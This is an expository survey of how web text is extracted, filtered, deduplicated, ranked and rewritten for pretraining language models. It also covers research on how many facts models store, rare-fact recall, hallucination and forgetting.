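Invented biographies make it possible to measure knowledge in bits, because their authors know how many answers were possible. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data is one of 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 dates, so knowing it is worth log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. A university, one of 300, is worth about 8.2 bits. All the attributes of one person come to about 47.6 bits. If the model is unsure of an answer, its loss shows how much is missing:

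bits stored = log₂(number of possible answers) − loss / ln 2

They added up these amounts, with a similar term for the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and none exceeded 2.3. The result hardly changed with the model's depth or width. After 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. An exposure is any statement of the fact, so one pass over a web archive may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only one to the title of a particular thesis.

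At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of facts, or 1.75 gigabytes. The parameters take up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so the facts would occupy an eighth of the file. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits barely reduced the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They base this on a word count and a guess at how much knowledge each word carries. They also assume a model that is trained on every fact 1,000 times and has nothing else to learn. Lu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), are less optimistic. They estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

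Morris and colleagues (2025) report a higher capacity, 3.6 bits per parameter, which measures something different from the 2-bit figure, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites it as a refinement. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and measured how much information about those strings the parameters held. That is closer to the total storage space for arbitrary data. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts tied to a name in ordinary sentences, and their models also had to learn the sentences. Multiplying 7 billion parameters by 3.6 bits therefore doesn't give the amount of factual knowledge a model can store.

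How much a model stores of the useful facts also depends on the rest of its training text. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model trained on text in which seven-eighths of the tokens were "junk" stored only a twentieth as many bits of the useful facts as a model trained without the junk, although both saw each useful fact 100 times. More exposure narrowed the gap, but the junk-free model still stored 1.3 times as many bits after 100 exposures as the model trained with junk did after 1,000.

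Starting every useful passage with the same special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model was given no instruction about what the token meant, but it evidently learned to prioritize storing the text that followed. A web address at the top of a page could serve the same purpose. Because the experiments used invented facts and small models, the factor of 20 is weak evidence of how much harm real web pages do. The experiments do show that the harm depends on how often the useful facts recur and on whether the model can distinguish useful text from the rest.

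### Rare facts

Most facts appear rarely on the web, and models are bad at recalling them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. Questions about famous subjects might be easier, so the researchers also retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions dropped.

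The number of facts a model learns from a source can rise suddenly as that source's share of the training data grows. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them, even after long training. Above that share, the number it learned rose quickly. Increasing the model's size produced a similar jump.

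Their explanation is that a model's capacity is limited and training uses it wherever it lowers the average loss most. A small dataset contributes little to the average, so a model may do better to ignore it and use the space for patterns in the web text. Once the dataset's share is large enough, learning it lowers the average loss more than learning those patterns would. Chang's threshold comes instead from forgetting between exposures, but both findings imply that a small, carefully made source can be wasted in a large mixture. Wikipedia, a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, is less at risk than Gu's biographies were, because many of its facts also appear on other pages.

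Counting mentions of a fact is hard in real text because a search for one phrasing misses the others. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect measure. They took eight point-in-time models, which are alike except that each was trained on web pages collected in a different year, from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 test questions, they measured how much the probability the models gave the question together with its correct answer varied from model to model. A large variation suggests that the web covers the subject unevenly from year to year.

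They then followed six other models through pretraining. Early on, the models did about equally well on stable and variable questions. By the end, they were more accurate on the variable ones in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test, by 7.3 points on average after a correction for guessing. The late improvement fits the idea that models learn unevenly covered knowledge later, but that idea doesn't predict the higher final accuracy. Fuller adjustments for difficulty also reduce the gap to 1.4 points, and to 22 of 36 combinations. Variation between years is also different from rarity, so the study is better evidence that models learn different kinds of knowledge at different times than that they learn rare facts last.

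### How rare facts lead to invented answers

When a model lacks a fact, it often produces a false one in the same confident tone, which is called hallucination. Zucchet and colleagues tested their small models on people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, the models gave each possible answer a probability roughly equal to its overall frequency, which is reasonable without information about the person. As soon as the models began to learn individual facts, they also began to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people, because the lookup that returns a birthplace for a known name also returns something for an unknown one. Confidence was lower on average for unfamiliar people, so it was a partial signal of whether the model had learned about a person.

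Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They build on an old statistical result that the share of observations occurring exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. For example, a naturalist who has recorded many species only once should expect to find many new ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a training set appear exactly once, many other birthdays are missing and can't be inferred from the rest of the text. The paper concludes that a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

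The bound applies to a model whose probabilities match its training text and that answers even when it doesn't know. A model can avoid the error by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. More accurate training text would not remove this kind of error, because it comes from facts that are missing from the text.

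### Adding facts later

Developers can update a model with new facts after pretraining, without starting again, by continuing to train it on new text. But this can erase old facts much faster than Chang's curve suggests. In Chang's experiment, the model trained on ordinary, varied text after the invented passages. If the later text is all of one kind, nothing in it reinforces the other facts.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about a new group of invented people, its accuracy on the original group collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new one. The attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network with no attention behaved the same way. The damage therefore seems to be in the feed-forward layers, where new facts overwrite old ones.

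Wang and colleagues compared two remedies for forgetting. One penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old facts. In their mathematical analysis of a one-layer model, this slows the forgetting but doesn't change how much the model eventually forgets, and their experiments with larger models gave the same result. The other, replay, mixes some of the old text into the new. This changes how much the model eventually forgets, because the old facts still contribute to the loss.

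Outsiders seldom have a developer's old training text, so Wang and colleagues also had the model generate its own replay text, prompted with the most informative fragments of the new documents. When half of the training text was replay, a small model still began up to 59 per cent of its answers about the original people correctly. With 10 per cent replay, the figure ranged from 15 to 45 per cent, depending on which parameters the training could change. In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. Its score on the non-legal subjects of a general exam with four choices per question was 40 per cent with replay, compared with 22 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing. Replay also raised its score on the law questions from 24 to 31 per cent.

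## The case for selecting the best of the web

Training on a trillion tokens takes about the same amount of computation whether the text is good or bad, and the web holds more text than most developers have the computing power to use. Advocates of strict selection conclude that a developer with fixed computing power should use it on the best pages. Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk text reduces how many useful facts a model learns is one reason to expect this to work. Better evidence comes from training runs in which only the text differs.

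Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, usually called DCLM, compared ways of selecting training text from the web. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training recipe for models of several sizes, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so that any difference in scores had to come from the data or from chance. After 416 experiments they selected 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from that selection, correctly answered 64 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent after training with 6.6 times as much computing.

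That comparison isn't controlled, since Meta's model differed in more than its training text, but the team also tested the selection steps separately. Their main measure, the core score, averages results from 22 tests on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

### Getting the text out of the page

An extraction program has to separate a page's main text from its menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but that text still contains much of this clutter. In the DCLM tests, models with 1.4 billion parameters reached a core score of 20.7 on the ready-made text, 24.1 on text extracted with resiliparse and 24.5 on text extracted with trafilatura. Because the two programs gave similar scores, developers have mostly treated extractors as interchangeable and picked one for its speed or its yield.

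Despite the similar scores, the choice of extractor greatly changes which pages end up in the training set. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through resiliparse, trafilatura and a third program, jusText, then applied the DCLM filters to each version. Of the pages that passed in at least one version, 61 per cent passed in only one. The filters work on the extracted text, so a page can pass or fail depending on which paragraphs the extractor kept.

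Pooling the pages that survived filtering from different extractors yielded up to 71 per cent more tokens, or 58 per cent more after another round of deduplication, and models trained on them scored about the same on standard tests. Pooling also worked better than loosening the filter on one extractor's output. With roughly 650 billion tokens to draw on in each case, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 per cent on MMLU when trained on the pooled pages and 47.4 per cent when trained on the loosely filtered ones.

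The choice of extractor matters far more for tables. JusText usually deletes them, and trafilatura can lose the contents of their cells. The team added pages with data tables to the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model, which then scored 11.9 on questions about Wikipedia tables when resiliparse had extracted the pages, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. Developers seldom test a new corpus on tables, so they could easily miss such a loss.

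Better extractors may still help with ordinary prose. *Dripper* (2025) replaces the hand-written extraction rules with a small language model. In a controlled run on the same Common Crawl snapshots, training on its text gave better results than training on trafilatura's on general knowledge and reading comprehension.

### Language checks and hand-written rules

Next, a small classifier estimates how likely each page is to be in the wanted language, and the pipeline drops pages that score below a threshold. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, required a score of 0.65 for English in FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, report a stricter threshold of 0.99 for C4, an older corpus.

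Hand-written rules then remove text by features that a program can count. C4's rules drop lines that don't end in a full stop or similar mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing a curly bracket, which is common in computer code. Penedo and colleagues tried such rules on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The punctuation rule gave the largest improvement of any one rule on a test in which models choose sensible endings, but it deleted about 30 per cent of the tokens. The other rules together did better than the punctuation rule and removed only about 7 per cent, so the team used only those.

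To find new rules, the team then computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of one crawl, picked out the ones that differed most, and trained models to test 16 candidate rules. They kept three: one drops pages on which at most 12 per cent of lines end in punctuation, and the others target repeated lines and very short ones. Together, the three rules removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 per cent.

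Filtering rules tuned on ordinary prose can do badly on other kinds of text. One common rule removes pages with too few alphabetic characters because they may be garbled, but it also removes pages full of formulae. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that the usual rules would keep only 32.6 per cent of their 39.1 billion pages. They removed five rules, loosened three and let pages about mathematics, science and code skip this stage, after which 87.3 per cent remained. A separate model then had to catch the bad pages that the looser rules let through. Models with 3 billion parameters scored 1.8 per cent higher on average when trained on the finished corpus than when trained on rival ones. However, the corpora differed in every stage, so the gain cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

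### Finding near-copies

The same news story or advertisement can appear on thousands of pages with small changes. To detect this, a program splits each page into overlapping runs of words, typically five words long, and compares the sets of runs. The Jaccard index of two pages is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

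"The ferry to the island leaves at noon" contains four five-word runs. Changing "noon" to "nine" alters only the last one, so the two sentences share three of five distinct runs, and their index is 3/5, or 0.6. A one-word change lowers the index much less in a longer text. In the middle of a 500-word page, it leaves an index of about 0.98.

Nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each run an arbitrary-looking number, always the same for the same run, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages get the same smallest number if the run with the smallest number across both pages appears in each of them. For the ferry sentences, this happens with probability 3/5, which equals their Jaccard index.

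One number per page is too crude, so Penedo and colleagues use 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treat two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For two pages with Jaccard index *s*, the probability of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to 21 per cent for the ferry sentences, 77 per cent when *s* is 0.75 and more than 99.9 per cent when *s* is 0.9. The program can find matching groups by sorting instead of comparing every pair of pages.

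Removing duplicates makes a model much less likely to copy its training text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without its duplicates and had each generate 100,000 samples. After one pass over the original corpus, 1.9 per cent of the tokens a model generated were part of passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate pages cut this to 0.19 per cent, and removing repeated passages cut it to 0.14 per cent. Although trained on less text, the models without duplicates predicted new text as well as the original one, and sometimes better. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces copying, but some copying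 remains, probably because no method fast enough for a huge corpus catches every duplicate.

The effect on knowledge is less clear. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues did not test tasks that require recalling facts, and the experiments in the previous section showed that a model needs many exposures to a fact to learn it.

Removing too many copies can also leave a worse corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls in FineWeb, working backwards from the newest. This cut the collection to 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the models. It deleted about 90 per cent of the text in one crawl from 2013. The team then removed duplicates within that deleted text and trained a model on it, which did better than a model trained on the remaining tenth. The surviving pages had more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in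 later crawls, so an old page with no later copy is more often junk. Removing duplicates only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models.

MinHash misses pages that share a template but differ in many details, such as salary calculators for different American states. Comparing pages by meaning can catch these but makes more mistakes. When Li, Zhou and colleagues tried a fixed similarity threshold, 37.5 per cent of the matches were wrong even among the most similar pairs. They reduced the error rate to 28 per cent by deleting a page only if it resembled several others.

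### Quality classifiers

After these steps, most of the remaining pages are readable, and the developer must choose which ones to prefer. A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles a set of reference texts, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages. The DCLM team compared several ways of ranking pages, using models with 1.4 billion parameters.

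| Which pages the method prefers | Core score |
|---|---|
| No ranking, only rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts well | 29.0 |
| Pages that a simple word-based classifier rates as similar to reference texts | 30.2 |

The best method was one of the simplest, a program called fastText that looks at words and pairs of words. Its lead over using no ranking is probably real, but the next few methods scored too close together to rank with confidence. On a closely related score, Li, Gardner and colleagues found that repeated runs of this size had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points.

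The choice of reference texts matters more than the choice of method. A model with 6.9 billion parameters had a core score of 41.0 when the references were example answers for AI assistants and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. With Wikipedia as the reference, the score was 35.7, lower than the 36.9 the team got from RefinedWeb, a dataset made with rules and deduplication but no quality classifier. A badly chosen reference can give worse results than using no quality classifier. Stricter filtering also helped, with a score of 41.0 from keeping the top 10 per cent of pages and 38.7 from keeping the top 20 per cent. The team also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited value for choosing training text.

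FineWeb-Edu instead uses a large model's ratings as its reference. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level. They trained a small model to imitate the ratings and kept pages with a score of at least 3, which reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They then trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from the educational pages. Training on the educational pages raised accuracy from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so the model's margin over chance on that test grew by half.

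Selecting data takes little compute compared with training a large model. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of processor time, while the DCLM team needed about 7,300 hours on the same kind of processor to train one 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the method works outside English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that an existing 7-billion-parameter model got consistently better results when trained further on filtered Romanian web text than on the unfiltered version.

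### What a quality score measures

Most people explain these results by saying that a classifier finds web pages resembling the reference texts, which the developer would use directly if there were enough of them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that this is mostly wrong. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of reference texts and ordinary web pages gives document *x* the score

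s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the document's probabilities under the two collections. Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio p_ref / p_web. A page therefore scores well by being much more typical of the reference set than of the web, even if it isn't especially typical of the reference set.

Suppose a chatty answer about holidays has a relative probability of 4 both in the reference set and on the web, while a careful explanation of tides has 1 in the reference set and 0.1 on the web. The chatty answer is four times as probable in the reference set, but it scores 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. The explanation scores 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the filter ranks it higher.

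The team tested how this affects models with 350 million parameters, using several reference sets. As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose, but the models' loss on the reference texts, which the classifier was supposed to imitate, fell at first and then rose again. With the strictest filters and two of the reference sets, the models predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

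To explain this, the team divided one reference set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the highest-scoring part, which was also closest to the benchmark, and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring part, which resembled ordinary web pages. In effect, the classifier had filtered the reference set as well as the web. A rival method selects web pages to match the whole reference set. Models trained on those pages predicted the reference texts better but had lower benchmark scores, except when the reference set was the benchmark itself.

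In a further experiment, the team used a classifier to pick the top 20 per cent of the web as a new, very large reference set. They trained a second classifier on this set and kept only the top 1 per cent of pages. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.1 per cent for a model trained directly on the reference set. The team concludes that filtering can beat training on high-quality text even when such text is plentiful. But the "high-quality" text was itself a fifth of the web, chosen by a classifier, so the result mainly shows that a stricter filter beat a looser one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully written text.

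They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. The likelihood ratio and the losses support the claim that filters don't imitate the reference set. The advice is harder to reconcile with the benchmark scores, which mostly kept rising as the filter became stricter, well after it had removed the obvious junk.

### Test questions and mixture weights

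Web pages sometimes contain benchmark questions with their answers, and a filter that favours question-and-answer pages might collect them. To check this, the DCLM team searched their corpus for MMLU questions that appeared with at least one of their answer options, deleted them, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 52.7 per cent on MMLU, up from 51.8 per cent before the deletion, so copied questions don't explain the gains on that benchmark. This kind of matching can still miss reworded questions.

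The last decision is how often to sample each kind of text. Many developers add Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to their web text, but the benefit depends on how well they have filtered the web text. In 1.4-billion-parameter models, replacing a third of the web text with such sources raised the core score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when it came from the DCLM selection.

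Marin's September 2026 pipeline, which Held describes, sets these proportions by experiment. It began with 25.25 trillion tokens in 18.71 billion documents. Deduplication across all the sources removed 2.13 trillion tokens. The team then deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. About 23 trillion tokens remained, with most of the selection still to be done.

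The team sorted the documents into 40 topics and five bands of quality, with separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. Each of the resulting 200 groups needed a sampling weight. To choose the weights, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and tested them on benchmarks. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the benchmark results from the 200 weights, and used it to guide the final mixture. This method gives poor pages a low weight instead of discarding them, and lets the model train on good pages many times.

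This saves a lot of computing if small models respond to data the same way large ones do. The DCLM results suggest that they often do. Across ten datasets, the scores of 6.9-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 412-million-parameter models and 0.98 with those of 2.8-billion-parameter models. But Marin's problem is finer-grained, and with about five runs for each weight, the regression can hardly give a precise estimate for every group.

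### Whose writing the filters drop

Critics object that a filter for "quality" also selects for the dialect, subjects and social background of the people whose writing served as its standard. The clearest case is C4's crude filter, which excludes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. By their counts, it removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

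Quality classifiers have a similar bias. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) found that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The 2026 review also warns that language identification is unreliable for minority dialects, so a pipeline may discard text in them before any quality classifier runs. FineWeb-Edu shows some of this effect. Models trained on it predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than models trained on FineWeb did, but predicted tweets in African American English less well. The educational filter also reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

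A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four offensive-text filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. C4's word list flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier from another open corpus flagged 8.1 per cent of the same sentences. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged.

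The team calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't give the share of all such mentions that a filter would remove. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, and the team had deliberately included many on which the filters disagreed. The differences between filters are still striking, which suggests that much of the harm comes from particular tools. Word lists look like the easiest to give up, because Penedo and colleagues matched C4's score on the sentence-ending test by applying rules about punctuation, length and boilerplate.

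Biased selection can also reduce a model's abilities. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that models trained on text chosen by the DCLM classifier predicted code worse than models trained on text chosen for variety. The best overall result came from combining the filtered web text with separately chosen code. Developers can repair a gap like this because they have benchmarks for code. Few benchmarks cover dialects, so developers who tune a pipeline on benchmark scores won't see from those scores when it drops dialect text.

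### Selecting for the tests

Developers choose filters by their benchmark scores, so they may end up with text that suits the benchmarks and little else. An early study from the research group EleutherAI, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering made a model worse on a wide range of tasks. It suggests that a quality score only approximates what the developer wants, and that optimizing hard enough for that score harms the real goal.

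Later classifiers are better, but their selections are more closely tied to benchmarks. The DCLM team picked its reference texts by comparing benchmark scores. Marin's regression predicts benchmark scores directly. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best results on one benchmark by using its questions as the reference set, and they regard classifier filtering as a way to align training text with evaluations.

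They also propose a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict the dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one does. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text is easier to learn from. Their experiments mostly showed this pattern when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked web pages by classifier score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that text is better for every purpose.

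The DCLM results are partly reassuring. Compared with RefinedWeb, the best filter raised the core score by 4.1 points at 6.9 billion parameters, but the average over all 53 tests rose by only 1.6. Some of the benefit may therefore be specific to the 22 core tests. However, the team chose those tests because they give a clear signal in small models, and the others may be too hard for a model of this size. The final model also did reasonably well at open-ended answers after fine-tuning on public examples. It won 16.6 per cent of comparisons with a reference model's answers, while Google's Gemma won 10.4 per cent and Llama 3 won 22.9 per cent.

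## The case for rewriting text or generating it

Strict selection leaves a developer short of text. The DCLM team ended up with 3.8 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion. The company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A developer who needs that much can loosen the filter, repeat the same pages or have a model produce more good text. Supporters of the last option point out that a badly written page often contains something worth learning, which a model could preserve by cleaning or rephrasing the page. Some developers also have a model write entirely new text.

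An invented web page will show how the methods differ. It has three lines:

> Home | Timetable | Contact us
>
> The boat goes at 12 noon every day exept Sunday, 40 mins to the island, bikes free
>
> Book now and save 10%!

### Writing textbooks from scratch

In the oldest method, a large model writes new text from a prompt. A prompt asking for a textbook passage about ferries might produce this:

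Ferries carry people and vehicles across water where a bridge would cost too much. Most follow a timetable, so passengers can plan the rest of their journey.

The prose is clean, but it leaves out the noon departure and the free bicycles because the generator was not given the page. Everything in the passage comes from what the generator had already learned in training.

Microsoft's phi models made this approach famous. *BeyondWeb*, a report from Datology AI, which sells data curation, reports that early phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of generated and web text, outperformed models up to ten times their size. Cosmopedia, an open imitation, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral, but these total only about 27 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Beam trained on. Generating trillions of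 tokens with a large model is expensive, and Microsoft itself relied partly on rephrasing by the time of Phi-4.

### Rephrasing existing pages

A rephrasing model receives the text of a page and an instruction, such as to turn it into questions and answers. The ferry page might become:

> When does the ferry leave? At noon, every day except Sunday. How long does the crossing take? Forty minutes, and bicycles travel free.

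The facts now come from the page, so the rephraser needs to know very little about ferries, and a small, cheap model is enough. Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, or WRAP, introduced this method for web text in 2024. According to Datology AI, it made pretraining more than three times as fast.

NVIDIA then applied rephrasing on a much larger scale. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes the resulting dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models wrote 1.9 trillion. NVIDIA reports in *Announcing Nemotron-CC* that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU after training on a trillion tokens from the best part of this dataset than after training on DCLM. NVIDIA had also changed the quality classifiers, so the gain isn't due to rephrasing alone.

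BeyondWeb, Datology AI's own method, varies the format, style and structure of the rewritten pages. The company trained models on mixtures of 60 per cent ordinary web text from RedPajama, a lightly curated dataset, and 40 per cent synthetic text. With BeyondWeb as the synthetic text, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens averaged 63.7 per cent on 14 benchmarks. That was 2.6 points more than a model of the same size trained on as many tokens scored with NVIDIA's rephrased text, 5.1 more than with Cosmopedia and 7.1 more than with RedPajama alone. The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, a result the company describes as training 7.7 times faster.

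That figure counts training tokens and leaves out the computing used for rewriting. The comparison also favours BeyondWeb because its rephraser started from a high-quality selection of DCLM pages, so some of the 7.1 points must come from selection. The comparison with NVIDIA's text is fairer because NVIDIA also started from pages that a classifier had picked.

Selection and rewriting therefore work together more than their advocates' dispute suggests. Datology AI found that when good pages are scarce, rephrasing them improves a model more than rephrasing poorer pages, even though it repeats the same knowledge. Yandex, the Russian search company, uses classifiers to pick out factual web pages before augmenting them, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

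### Turning the raw page into training text

A rephraser can't restore a paragraph or table that the extraction program has lost. Some developers therefore give a model the whole page. *AICC* (2025) describes an early version of this approach, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters labels the parts of the HTML to keep. The resulting corpus has 7.3 trillion tokens.

In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to do the later cleaning as well. A program first converts the page to plain text and numbers its lines. ReScraper lists the lines that aren't part of the main content, then keeps the rest as it is, edits it, rewrites it or deletes the whole page. For the ferry page, it might remove lines 1 and 3 and keep line 2, including its misspelling. Only rewriting can add words, and it is meant for pages that contain something educational but are too messy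 to fix by cutting.

The team ran ReScraper on 18 million Common Crawl pages, which held 17.69 billion tokens of extracted text, and it returned 7.44 billion tokens. They compared this output with that of hand-written rules and other model-based cleaners, including UltraX, a model that edits extracted text, and DataOrchestra, which uses one model to assign work to two others. The table gives DCLM core scores.

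| Cleaning method | Tokens left | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.69 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.16 billion | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.04 billion | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| UltraX | 10.78 billion | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.60 billion | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 7.44 billion | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

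ReScraper came first at every size, by about a point or less. At the smallest size, the team trained five models on ReScraper's text and five on UltraX's, and the worst ReScraper model beat the best UltraX one. The two larger sizes had one run each. The 1.2-point lead at 1.4 billion parameters is hard to distinguish from chance, because repeated runs of that size varied so much in the previous section's extraction experiments. The team had also tried several versions of ReScraper and kept the one with the highest core score at that size. The next best version scored 26.6, less than half a point above UltraX.

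None of the baselines ranks pages with a quality classifier, which was the most effective step in the DCLM experiments. The results show that a small model can clean pages at least as well as the usual rules, but they don't show whether cleaning works better than strict selection.

Rewriting accounted for part of the gain. When the team left out the rewritten pages, the corpus shrank by 11 per cent and the score at 1.4 billion parameters fell from 27.3 to 25.2. Leaving menus and other clutter in the text lowered the score more, to 22.8.

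The method takes far more computation than a classifier. Cleaning the pages took 494 hours of processor time, about twice as long as training the 1.4-billion-parameter model on them. Per token, that is roughly 70 times the processor time needed to score pages for FineWeb-Edu, even though the cleaning ran on a newer processor. A developer only has to clean a corpus once, so the method makes more sense for a large model, or for text that many models will share.

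In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives a general language model written instructions describing useful training text. The model reads each page's raw HTML and either turns it into text or discards the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Nemotron-CC is the more demanding comparison, because DCLM deliberately discards about nine-tenths of the pages that reach its classifier.

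Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, tested on two sets of evaluations, had up to 12.9 per cent fewer bits per byte when they trained on this text than when they trained on either rival's. Bits per byte is the loss converted to a different unit:

bits per byte = total loss on a text / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently, which is why Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) uses the same measure to compare models from several companies. For example, a loss of 2.5 per token, with tokens averaging 4.5 bytes, is 2.5 / (0.693 × 4.5), or 0.80 bits per byte. A 12.9 per cent reduction lowers that to 0.70 and raises the model's typical probability for the right token from about 8 to about 11 per cent.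 This is a substantial improvement in prediction, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in points on an exam such as MMLU.

Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so Liang trained a fast substitute from three small models: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a version of BERT with 68 million. The substitute agreed with the large model on 94.6 per cent of decisions about which pages to keep. It also lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 per cent at the two larger sizes. The finished dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as the pretraining mix of the smaller Olmo 3 model.

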